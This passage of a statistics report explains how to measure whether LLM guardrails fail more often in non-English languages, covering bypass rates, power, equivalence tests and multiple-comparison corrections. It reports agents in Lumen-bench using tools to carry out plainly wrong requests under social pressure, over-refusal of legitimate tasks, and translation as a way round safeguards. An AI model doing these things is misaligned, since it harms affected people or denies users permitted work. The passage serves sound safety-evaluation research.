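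Another approach is to remove the randomness by having the model always choose its most likely next word, as Neuwinger and colleagues did in their tests. Miller advises against this unless researchers want to study that setting, because it changes the model's behaviour and may not make the estimate more precise.

Testing without randomness can also change the size of a gap. Suppose a tenth of the prompts get a harmful answer 30% of the time in English and 60% of the time in Polish, and the rest always get a safe one. The failure rates are 3% and 6%. If the model always gave its more likely response, it would refuse all of that tenth in English and comply with all of it in Polish, so the gap would grow from 3 points to 10. Real answers depend on many word choices, so the effect would rarely be this simple, but a test without randomness may not show what users will experience.

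### Testing only the prompts refused in English

Some researchers test whether translation gets past a guardrail by looking only at prompts that received a safe answer in English. The share of these that fail in another language is often called the bypass rate. This rate can be well above zero even when there is no gap between the two languages, so it does not measure the gap. Its appeal is that it leaves out prompts that the model would have answered harmfully anyway.

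If a model fails on 5% of 1,000 parallel prompts in English and 5% in Polish, and the failures are independent, then about 5% of the 950 prompts answered safely in English will fail in Polish. This 5% bypass rate makes it look as if translation into Polish has weakened the guardrail, but it leaves out the prompts that fail only in English, and there are just as many of those. Starting from the prompts answered safely in Polish would give a bypass rate of 5% for English.

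A bypass rate can never be negative, so a language that is safer than English will usually still have a positive one. If the model failed on 10% of the prompts in English and 5% in Polish, and the failures were again independent, the bypass rate would still be 5%, although the true gap is −5 points. In the example for McNemar's test, the bypass rate would be 25 of 960, or 2.6%, compared with a gap of 1.5 points.

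Rerunning the selected prompts in English only partly solves the problem. If each prompt has a 5% chance of failing on every run, about 5% of the selected prompts will fail in the second English run, and the false gap disappears. But if the model always fails on the same prompts, the selection has removed every English failure, and the second run will have a failure rate of zero. Keeping all the prompts avoids the problem in both cases.

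Selection can also happen before testing begins. If researchers build a test set from prompts that a model refused in English and then test the same model on translations, its English failure rate will be artificially low. The gap will look too large even if they use every prompt in the set and the correct paired test.

The rule for selecting prompts can change which model looks safest. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Average bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. Migone compared three rules for selecting prompts based on safety in English, all meant to estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the rule, even though the models' answers were the same.

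Rates this high are unlikely to come only from the selection. A model with a bypass rate of 21.9% fails in the other language on at least that share of the prompts it handled safely in English, so it would have to fail on at least 18% of all the prompts in English for there to be no overall gap. However, Migone also found that the models' shared ranking of languages was confounded by degenerate translations, so a high bypass rate in a particular language may partly reflect bad prompts.

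### Comparing two gaps

A significant gap in one model but not in another isn't enough to show that the first model treats the language worse. On RefusEU, Llama 3.1 70B has a significant Lithuanian gap of 1.6 points, with a p-value of 0.03. Qwen2.5 14B gave 43 harmful answers in English and 55 in Lithuanian, a gap of 0.9 points with a p-value of about 0.2. The two gaps differ by 0.8 points, and the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −1.2 to 2.8, so the data don't show that Llama has the larger gap. Both models answered the same questions, so a calculation using the result for each question might narrow the interval somewhat.

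*Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) applies the same principle to a multilingual benchmark, to test whether using different reference labels changes the margin between two annotators. In Hindi, one annotator led by 4.0 points under the original labels and trailed by 1.3 under a reviewer's labels. Only the first margin was significantly different from zero, but that alone would not show that the labels affected the margin. The study therefore tested the change in the margin, which was 5.3 points, with an interval from 2.6 to 8.1. In Polish, it could not distinguish the change from zero.

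Comparing languages in the supreme-court experiment requires a similar test. The preface produced a statistically significant increase in Apertus's refusals in both German and French, though the observed increase was much smaller in German. Determining whether the preface has a stronger effect in French requires a confidence interval for the difference between the two increases.

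## How many prompts does it take to detect a gap, or to show there is none?

A test with too few prompts can easily miss a real gap between languages. A test's power is the probability that it will find a statistically significant difference when a gap of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, so even a well-planned test misses a gap of that size one time in five.

### Detecting a gap

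If each language has its own prompts, and the true failure rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of prompts needed per language is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting the difference between 4% and 6% takes 7.85 × 0.0948 / 0.0004, or about 1,860 prompts per language. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting half the gap takes roughly four times as many prompts.

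With 100 prompts per language, the 95% interval around this gap would be about ±6 points, and the power would be at most about 10%. A test this small also exaggerates the gaps it finds. If 4 of the 100 English prompts fail, the other language needs 12 failures for a p-value below 0.05, so the reported gap would be 8 points, four times the true one. Tests of this size are not unusual. Kanepajs and colleagues used 100 harmful prompts per language, and *Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models* (2025) used 100 from each of two English collections for its tests in Danish, Greek and Irish.

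On a parallel test set, the number depends on d, the share of prompts that have different results in the two languages:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [d − (p₂ − p₁)²] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If 1% of prompts fail only in English and 3% only in the other language, d is 4%, and about 780 prompts are enough to detect the same 2-point gap.

Before the test, researchers have to guess d, the share of prompts on which two languages get different verdicts, or estimate it from a small trial. In M-ALERT, GPT-4o got the same verdict in all five languages for 95% of prompts, so English and any one other language disagreed on at most 5%. If 5% is a realistic value for d, detecting a 2-point gap would take about 970 prompts.

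The next table gives the number of prompts needed per language for 80% power, first for separate prompts and then for parallel ones. The parallel figures assume that three quarters of the prompts that fail in English also fail in the other language.

| English failure rate | Gap of 0.5 points | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,670 / 2,350 | 1,550 / 970 | 580 / 430 | 180 / 160 |
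| 1% | 7,750 / 3,130 | 2,320 / 1,170 | 770 / 480 | 210 / 160 |
| 4% | 25,550 / 7,840 | 6,740 / 2,350 | 1,860 / 780 | 380 / 210 |
| 10% | 57,760 / 17,260 | 14,750 / 4,700 | 3,840 / 1,370 | 680 / 310 |

The smallest numbers are somewhat too low, because the formulas are rough when only a few prompts fail. A low failure rate makes a gap of a given size easier to detect, but the gaps worth detecting are then usually smaller too. The safest recent models have very low failure rates. For example, Qwen3.5 27B failed on 0.3% of the prompts translated into Bulgarian in the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues. Telling a true rate of 0.3% from one of 0.6% would take about 7,800 separate prompts per language.

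Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new test, based on an example with a 3-point difference. According to the table, 1,000 parallel prompts could detect a 2-point gap, but not a 1-point gap, when the English failure rate is 4%. Collecting several answers per prompt can help when new prompts are hard to get. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The gain would be much smaller for a model whose answers to the same prompt rarely vary.

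### What existing test sets can detect

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight common test sets to detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power was 22.6% for AdvBench, which has 520 harmful requests, and 18.7% for HarmBench, which has 400. None of the eight reached 80%. Kaur was comparing two models, but the same calculation applies to two languages tested with separate prompts.

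The table below shows the smallest gap that each test set could detect with 80% power if the English failure rate is 4%, under the same assumption about overlapping failures as before. AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT are in English, so researchers would have to translate them first.

| Test set | Prompts per language | Smallest gap, separate samples | Smallest gap, paired comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
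| Kanepajs and colleagues | 100 | 11.5 points | 8.9 points |
| MSafeTemp, HarmBench part | 200 requests | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 5.6 points | 3.8 points |
| HarmBench | 400 | 4.8 points | 3.1 points |
| AdvBench | 520 | 4.1 points | 2.6 points |
| RefusEU | 1,400 | 2.3 points | – |
| M-ALERT | about 15,000 | 0.7 points | 0.4 points |

The MSafeTemp row is a worst case because it counts each request only once, even though the many versions of each request add some information. The other rows are best cases because they treat all prompts as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the reported standard error is half the true one, a test needs four times as many prompts as its designers thought.

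A gap in over-refusal usually takes more prompts to detect, because the rates are higher. XSTest, a common test of over-refusal, has 250 harmless prompts. If a model refuses 10% of them in English, a translated version could detect a gap of about 6 percentage points with a paired comparison and about 9 without one.

### Intervals for rare failures

A model that gives no harmful answers to 100 prompts may still have a failure rate of about 3%. If the true rate is p, the probability of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

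upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug studies in which no patient had a particular side effect, and also recommends checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. A guardrail test that finds no failures likewise means little if the prompts were easy to refuse or the judge missed harmful answers.

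The usual formula for a confidence interval is unreliable when failures are rare. If a test finds no failures, the measured rate and its standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved that the model never fails. With one failure in 100, the interval runs from about −1% to 3%, although a failure rate can't be negative. The formula uses the normal approximation, which assumes that measured rates follow a symmetrical bell curve around the true rate. When failures are rare, the distribution is lopsided because the count can't go below zero.

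*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested several kinds of interval on simulated data with known true rates, drawn evenly from 0 to 100%. The usual 95% interval uses a normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. With 100 questions, it contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. It does far worse when failures are rare. If the true rate is 1%, a test with 100 prompts has a 37% chance of finding no failures, in which case the interval always misses the true rate, so it contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

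Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that a simple significance test would not reject, given the data. For a measured rate p from n prompts, and with z = 1.96, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Their other recommendation is a Bayesian interval. It starts by assuming that all failure rates are equally likely, then updates this with the data. The resulting range contains the true rate with 95% probability if the starting assumption is reasonable. Another option, the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses exact probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage, but it is usually wider than necessary.

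| Failures in 100 prompts | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% | 0.0% to 3.6% |
| 1 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.0% to 5.4% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| 3 | −0.3% to 6.3% | 1.0% to 8.5% | 0.6% to 8.5% | 1.1% to 8.4% |

The upper limits in the first row are above 3% because these intervals split the 5% error between both sides, whereas the rule of three puts it all on one side. The choice among the last three columns hardly matters. Simple bootstrapping is not a good alternative, because resampling from 100 safe answers always gives 100 safe answers.

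Small samples also limit comparisons between two languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of Llama 3.1 8B with 75 prompts in English and five non-European languages. The model gave no harmful answers in English, 5 in Tagalog and 8 in Swahili. An exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.06 for Tagalog and 0.008 for Swahili. The English rate could still be as high as 4% by the rule of three, so even the Swahili result leaves the size of the gap very uncertain.

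For small samples like these, Bowyer and colleagues suggest drawing thousands of plausible failure rates for each language from its Bayesian distribution and comparing them. This also gives the probability that one rate is higher, which a p-value does not. The probability that Tagalog has a higher failure rate than English is 98.6%, assuming every pair of rates was equally likely beforehand.

### Showing that there is no gap

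A non-significant result doesn't show that two languages have equal protection, since a small enough test won't produce a significant result even if there is a gap. Medical researchers have often made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated whether two treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test for a difference was not significant. Only 23% set a limit in advance on how large a difference would still count as equivalent and used a suitable test.

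AI developers make similar claims about compressed models, saying that these smaller versions perform as well as the originals. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 such claims and found that none had stated beforehand how large a difference in performance would still count as equivalence.

No finite test can show that two failure rates are exactly equal, but an equivalence test can show that the gap is probably smaller than some margin, the largest gap researchers would treat as unimportant. The usual null hypothesis for this test is that the true gap is at least as large as the margin in either direction. Researchers reject it if two one-sided tests, one for each direction, are both significant at the 5% level. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within the margin in both directions.

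On RefusEU, Llama 3.1 70B gave harmful answers to 46 of 1,400 questions in each language, English and Polish. The standard error of the gap is 0.67 percentage points, so the 90% interval is 0 ± 1.645 × 0.67, or about ±1.1 points. That interval fits within a margin of 2 points but not 1. The next table adds three cases, each with a margin of 2 points.

| Comparison with English | Gap in points | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
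|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish on RefusEU, 46 and 46 of 1,400 | 0.0 | −1.1 to 1.1 | No | Yes |
| Lithuanian on RefusEU, 69 and 46 of 1,400 | 1.6 | 0.4 to 2.9 | Yes | No |
| Invented, 6 and 4 of 100 | 2.0 | −3.1 to 7.1 | No | No |
| Invented, 500 and 400 of 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes | Yes |

The test with 100 prompts is inconclusive. The test with 10,000 finds a real gap, but it is smaller than the margin. Similarly, on *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four of 12 models had significantly different scores in the two languages, but the differences were at most 4.8 points and all 12 passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10.

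The Polish result is weaker than it looks, because the rates in the appendix by Krasnodębska and colleagues give a gap of 3.5 points, well outside the 2-point margin. That margin is also only an illustration, chosen after the results were known. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats margins derived from the data as ruling out larger effects, without claiming equivalence.

The number of prompts for an equivalence test, if the true gap is zero and the power is to be 80%, is

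n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × v / margin²

v is 2p(1 − p) for separate prompts with the same failure rate p in both languages, and d for parallel prompts. At a failure rate of 4%, showing that any gap is within a 2-point margin takes about 1,640 separate prompts per language, or 430 parallel prompts if 1% of them fail only in English and 1% only in the other language. A 1-point margin takes four times as many. The number rises quickly if there is a true gap smaller than the margin. With true rates of 4% and 5%, showing that the gap is below 2 points would take about 5,300 separate prompts per language.

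Singh's published tables use 0.84 in place of 1.28. Both tests have to succeed, and 0.84 is right only when one does, so the resulting power is 60% rather than 80%. Singh's figure of 2,164 questions for MMLU, a general knowledge test, should therefore be about 3,000. The correction doesn't affect Singh's main finding, that the number of questions needed depends on how often two models disagree on individual questions rather than on how hard the questions are.

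An insensitive test makes languages look more alike than they are. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft for drug trials, warns that insensitivity makes false claims of equivalence more likely. In a guardrail test, if every prompt is easy to refuse, even a model with poor Polish guardrails will seem to protect Polish and English speakers equally. Researchers can check for this by running the same prompts on a model with known weaknesses. RefusEU passes one such check, since the copy of Llama without a refusal mechanism failed on 81% of the English questions and 89% of the Polish ones.

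### Choosing the margin

The margin is a judgement about how much extra harm is acceptable, so statistics alone cannot supply it. For safety comparisons, the European Medicines Agency suggests basing it on an acceptable increase in risk and fixing it before the trial. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, adds that if researchers would consider a difference important when looking for one, they can't call a difference of the same size unimportant in an equivalence test. By the same reasoning, a developer who would delay a new model because its English failure rate had risen by 2 points should not accept a 2-point gap in Polish.

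For mild harms, such as insults, a margin of 1 or 2 percentage points may be reasonable. A 2-point margin allows up to 20 more harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests than in English. If the English failure rate is 4%, that is a 50% increase. If it is 0.3%, the rate in the other language could be more than seven times as high, so a ratio is a better margin for very safe models. Showing that one rate is less than double the other takes about 26 failures in each language if the true rates are equal. That requires roughly 640 separate prompts per language at a failure rate of 4%, and 8,600 at 0.3%.

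Often only a higher failure rate outside English matters. A non-inferiority test then checks just the upper end of the interval. Llama 3.1 70B would pass this test in German on RefusEU, where its failure rate was 2.9 points lower than in English, but it would fail a two-sided equivalence test with a 2-point margin. A lower failure rate may also come from excessive caution, so over-refusal needs its own comparison and margin.

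Axelsson also describes how acceptable losses can add up when each new treatment is compared with the previous one. If Polish is within 2 points of English and Slovak within 2 points of Polish, Slovak could be almost 4 points worse than English. Comparing every language directly with English avoids this.

### Severe harms

A margin of 2 points is too wide for prompts that seek help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people. If the English failure rate is 0.1%, that margin would allow a rate 21 times as high in another language. A margin of 0.1 points would still allow the rate to double, and testing it would take about 17,000 separate prompts per language. The European Medicines Agency considers it bad practice to choose a margin only because a feasible trial can meet it. Researchers who cannot run a large enough test should say that they cannot show equivalence to the expected standard.

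For severe harms, setting a maximum failure rate for every language seems more useful than setting a maximum gap between languages. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can write in whichever language works, so a low rate in English offers little protection if the rate in Maltese is high. According to Kaur, ruling out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 prompts without a failure, ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995, and ruling out 0.01% takes about 30,000. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts 59% of the time.

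The judge must also be extremely accurate at failure rates this low. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a way to test whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit while allowing for the judge's mistakes. But if the true rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, there are about ten false alarms for every real failure. People who know the language would probably have to read every flagged answer.

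Skilled testers may provide stronger evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Kaur gives an invented example in which a team trying to get past a model's guardrails would succeed 90% of the time if the model is unsafe and 10% of the time if it is safe. If the team doesn't succeed, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Getting the same evidence from fixed prompts would take about 4,400 prompts without a guardrail failure, if the guardrails fail on 0.1% of prompts in an unsafe model and 0.05% in a safe one. The team's whole attempt counts as one trial, however many prompts it uses, because each prompt depends on the answers before it. To estimate the 90%, researchers would have to let the team try a model they already know to be unsafe, separately in each language.

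## How can a gap be tested across many languages and many models?

Comparing English with each of the 23 other official EU languages takes 23 tests. If a model were equally safe in every language, each test would still have a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²³, or 69%. Testing ten such models would produce 11 or 12 false positives on average.

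RefusEU has 11 languages besides English, so the same formula gives a 43% chance of at least one false positive. The real figure is closer to 30%, because the 11 tests all use the same English answers and so are not independent. If the English failure rate comes out too low by chance, every other language looks worse. This overlap makes it less likely that there are any false positives, but when there are, there may be several.

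### Correcting for many tests

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict but also keeps the chance of even one false positive to at most 5%. With 11 tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/11, the next smallest with 0.05/10, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its limit, and that result and all later ones count as not significant.

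The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false positives but is designed to keep their expected share of the significant results below 5%. It compares the k-th smallest of 11 p-values with a limit of 0.05 × k/11, finds the largest p-value within its limit, and counts that result and all those before it as significant.

The table shows both methods applied to the failures that Krasnodębska and colleagues counted for Llama 3.1 70B, using the unpaired test from the earlier sections.

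| Language | Gap with English, in points | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | −2.9 | below 0.000001 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 | Both |
| Slovenian | +4.1 | 0.000001 | 0.0050 | 0.0091 | Both |
| French | −2.4 | 0.00001 | 0.0056 | 0.0136 | Both |
| Spanish | −2.3 | 0.00003 | 0.0063 | 0.0182 | Both |
| Latvian | +2.4 | 0.0025 | 0.0071 | 0.0227 | Both |
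| Portuguese | −1.5 | 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0273 | Benjamini–Hochberg only |
| Lithuanian | +1.6 | 0.029 | 0.0100 | 0.0318 | Benjamini–Hochberg only |
| Italian | −1.0 | 0.11 | 0.0125 | 0.0364 | Neither |

Slovak, Czech and Polish have even higher p-values. Under Holm's method, the model is therefore significantly worse than in English in two languages (Slovenian and Latvian) and significantly better in three (German, French and Spanish). Portuguese and Lithuanian would each be significant if tested alone, but are not after Holm's correction. Both are significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg method, though Lithuanian only narrowly. A slightly more cautious version of the significance test gives Lithuanian a p-value of 0.036, which is over the limit.

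Holm's method seems the better choice for a public claim that a model is less safe in a particular language. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening, where a false positive only leads to a second look at one language. Both methods correct only for chance, so neither resolves the doubt about the French result, for which the paper's appendix gives different figures.

The outcome also depends on which tests count as one family. Someone who had planned to test only Portuguese would need no correction, and the p-value of 0.012 would be significant. But if the family were all 77 comparisons for the seven models in the RefusEU test, even the Latvian result for Llama 3.1 70B would not be significant under Holm's method. Researchers should therefore choose the family before they see the results.

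Differences that look substantial can lose statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, compared refusal rates when different parts of a request were in another language. Three differences of about 5.3 points were not significant after a Holm correction for six tests, but one of 13.7 points remained significant after a correction for twelve. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) reports a result that narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a limit of 0.0033. It also reports that an earlier version of its analysis corrected p-values that the software had already corrected, which made the results look less significant than they were.

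A stricter significance limit also requires more prompts. Detecting a difference between 4% and 6% takes about 1,860 separate prompts per language for a single comparison, and about 3,600 with a Bonferroni correction for 23 comparisons. Without the extra prompts, more real gaps will fail to reach significance.

### One test for a trend across 24 languages

Researchers can avoid most of these tests by asking a single question about all the languages together, such as whether failures become more common as the amount of text in a language falls. Kanepajs and colleagues did this in 2024 for five leading models of the time. With 100 harmful prompts in each of the 24 official EU languages, they had 2,400 answers per model, to which they fitted a logistic regression:

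P(failure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁X))

X is the logarithm of the language's percentage share of Common Crawl. β₀ sets the failure rate for a language with a share of 1%, where the logarithm is zero. β₁ is the slope, and a negative value means more failures in languages with less text.

The table gives the slopes, with p-values after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The last four columns show failure rates calculated from the published coefficients, assuming natural logarithms.

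| Model | β₁ | p-value | English | German | Polish | Maltese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.15 | below 0.001 | 3.6% | 4.9% | 5.7% | 13% |
| Mistral Large 2 | −0.19 | below 0.001 | 3.7% | 5.5% | 6.7% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.10 | 0.37 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.10 | 0.37 | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | +0.06 | 0.37 | 5.5% | 4.9% | 4.6% | 3.2% |

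For GPT-4o, β₀ is −2.71. Maltese makes up 0.0044% of Common Crawl, and the logarithm of 0.0044 is −5.43. The exponent is then −2.71 + 0.15 × 5.43 = −1.90, which gives a failure rate of 13%.

Only GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 have a significant trend. The same regression on harmless prompts found no significant trend in refusals for any of the five models, so there is no clear sign that those two refused fewer prompts of all kinds in languages with less text.

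A trend test can find a pattern that separate comparisons would miss. One hundred prompts per language are too few to distinguish a failure rate of 3.6% in English from 4.9% in German. But the rates in the table come from a fitted curve, so the Polish figure of 5.7% mostly reflects how GPT-4o did in the other 23 languages. Its real rate in Polish could be well above or below that.

The regression treats the 2,400 answers as independent, but the same 100 prompts recur in every language. The effect on the p-value is hard to predict. If some prompts are equally hard to refuse in every language, the test is less sensitive than it could be, for the same reason that an unpaired test is. If some prompts get much harder to refuse as text becomes scarcer while others don't, the p-value is too small.

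The 100 answers in one language also share influences such as translation quality. If the Greek translations are poor, all 100 Greek answers may shift together, and the regression counts that shift as 100 independent pieces of evidence. A second analysis by Kanepajs and colleagues avoids this problem by fitting a straight line to the 24 failure rates, one per language. Both trends are still significant, with p-values of 0.011 for GPT-4o and 0.001 for Mistral Large 2.

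But even 24 languages overstates the evidence, because most of them have fairly similar values of X. English, Irish and Maltese account for about two thirds of the variation in X. The slope therefore depends heavily on how English compares with Irish and Maltese, the two languages in which machine translation is probably worst. They were also the only official EU languages missing from ChatGPT's list of supported languages at the time. The trend is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o was less safe at the far end of the scale, but much weaker evidence about German or Polish.

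### Thirty models, each compared with itself

A regression like this describes one model at a time. To find out whether models in general are less safe in one language than in another, researchers can treat each model as one observation. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 models in English, Portuguese, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi.

The models acted as office assistants with 21 software tools for tasks such as editing records and sending messages. Each of the 108 scenarios contains a request for something plainly wrong, such as filtering out female job applicants. A model failed if it used a tool to carry out the request, even if it objected in its reply. Each scenario has six versions, five of which add a sentence of social pressure, such as a claim that the boss needs it urgently, for a total of 648 requests per language. Every model received these requests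 under two system prompts, which are the standing instructions an operator gives a model. The "ethical" prompt included an instruction to refuse harmful requests, and the "neutral" prompt did not.

For each model, Bonás and colleagues subtracted the failure rate in English from the rate in the other language. They then used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which leaves out models with no difference, ranks the other differences by size, and checks whether the ranks of the positive differences add up to more than chance would explain. They used Holm's method to correct for testing four languages under each system prompt. The average gaps in the table are for the 28 models with complete data.

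| System prompt | Language | Models worse than in English | Better | Tied | p-value after Holm | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Portuguese | 14 | 5 | 11 | 0.007 | +0.4 |
| Ethical | Spanish | 10 | 8 | 12 | 0.37 | +0.6 |
| Neutral | Portuguese | 13 | 11 | 6 | 0.18 | +2.0 |
| Neutral | Spanish | 22 | 4 | 4 | 0.003 | +3.5 |

Failures were significantly more common in Portuguese than in English only under the ethical prompt, and in Spanish only under the neutral one. Because the test gives a lot of weight to consistency across models, a gap of 0.4 points was significant while gaps of 0.6 and 2.0 points were not. Under the ethical prompt, nearly three times as many models were worse in Portuguese as were better, whereas the Spanish average depends more on a few models with large gaps.

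Both significant results are fairly robust. Each holds when any one model is left out, and each also appears when any tool use that could change something counts as a failure, a criterion that needs no judge. On requests without social pressure, the p-value is 0.03 for Portuguese and 0.054 for Spanish. The tests were one-sided, checking only whether a language is worse than English, but two-sided tests would double the p-values and leave both significant results significant.

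The researchers wrote the scenarios in Portuguese and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate them into the other languages, so mistranslation into Portuguese cannot explain the Portuguese result. The English translations could still have made some requests sound more obviously wrong, and nobody who spoke both languages checked them systematically. The Spanish result compares a Spanish translation with an English one, so errors in either could have affected it.

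The thirty models also provide fewer than thirty independent observations, because eight of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and probably had similar training. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual knowledge test, accounts for this by including a separate effect for each model family, language and question in its regression.

Splitting the models into smaller groups means running more tests, which makes chance findings more likely. Among eight mid-priced models, for example, five did worse in Portuguese than in English under the ethical prompt, with a p-value of 0.037. Correcting for all the price groups and languages raised the p-value to 0.37.

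A result about models in general also doesn't help someone much in choosing one. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 took no harmful action in any language, so they had no gap on this test. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed only 61 of 110 legitimate tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110.

### Separating hard prompts from hard languages

To separate the difficulty of the prompts from the effect of the language, Zhang and colleagues, at Stanford University, used item response theory, a method from educational testing. Exams pose a similar problem, because a low mark can mean a weak student or a hard paper. Here the students are 61 configurations of 16 chat models, the exam questions are 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, and a safe answer counts as correct:

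P(safe answer) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. The table explains the six terms and gives each a value for a small calculation. The values for θ, δ, τ and α are typical of the fitted model, while the values for β and γ are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general | 1.30 |
| δ | How much safer this model is in the other language than in English (negative if less safe) | −0.26 |
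| β | How hard the prompt is to refuse in English | 0 |
| γ | How much harder the language makes every prompt, for every model | 0.20 |
| τ | How much harder this prompt is in this language than β and γ would predict | 0.46 |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | 2.7 |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, so the probability of a safe answer is σ(2.7 × 1.30), or 97.1%, and the failure rate is 2.9%. In the other language, the model's own weakness (δ) raises the failure rate to 5.7%. Adding the general effect of the language (γ) raises it to 9.4%, and adding the effect of the particular prompt (τ) raises it to 26%. The last increase is by far the largest, partly because τ is added when the failure rate is already higher. The curve is steeper there, so the same change in the brackets has a greater effect.

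γ, δ and τ are hard to tell apart. If every model fails more often in Italian, the language may be harder in general, or most of the prompts may have become harder in translation. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues choose 40 anchor prompts that seem to behave alike in all ten languages, and keep τ close to zero for them. For the other prompts, they assume τ is near zero unless there is clear evidence otherwise.

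This works well if only a minority of prompts change or if the changes go in both directions. In simulations where half the prompts had changed, only 4% of the chosen anchors were changed prompts when equal numbers had become harder and easier. When all the changed prompts had become harder, they made up 60% of the anchors, which is worse than picking at random. So if translation makes most Italian prompts easier to refuse, or most of them harder, the model's estimate of the language's effect may wrongly include the effect of translation.

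Italian is the only EU language besides English in the main dataset, so the results provide little evidence about the EU as a whole. The prompt with the largest value of τ in Italian, 5.0, is about stealing a car. A native Bengali speaker found that the Bengali translation of this prompt was about warming up a car instead. No native speaker checked the Italian translation, but the example shows how the model can identify prompts worth checking more closely.

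English was the worst language for 22 of the 61 configurations, compared with the six or so we would expect by chance if the ten languages were equally safe. Many of these configurations are versions of the same model, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with one configuration per model. English was worst for 6 of the 16 models, compared with the one or two expected by chance. Most of the six are Grok models, however, so the result is closer to a finding about one company's models than to six independent findings. The result changes little when Italian replaces English as the standard, with English still the worst language for 19 configurations.

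The model can also predict which answers will be safe in a language left out of its data. It scored 0.875 on this task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Presumably this works because prompts that are hard to refuse in nine languages are usually hard to refuse in the tenth. The model did worse when a whole family of language models was left out, scoring 0.834, slightly below the 0.863 from a simple table of past failure rates for each prompt and language.

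A test of all 24 EU languages could use a simpler version of item response theory that leaves out α. This version is an ordinary logistic regression with a separate effect for each model and each prompt. Researchers can add effects for languages and for particular combinations of model and language. The regression then estimates every gap at once and accounts for the repeated use of the same prompts. But it still cannot distinguish a weak guardrail from a systematically bad translation.

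### How pooling hides opposite gaps

Comparing English with the average of the other languages can hide gaps, because languages where a model does worse than in English can cancel out those where it does better. On RefusEU, Llama 3.1 70B gave harmful answers to 460 of the 15,400 questions in the 11 other languages, or 2.99%, compared with 3.29% in English, a difference that is not significant (p = 0.53). Yet even after Holm's correction, the model was significantly worse in Slovenian and Latvian than in English, and significantly better in German, French and Spanish.

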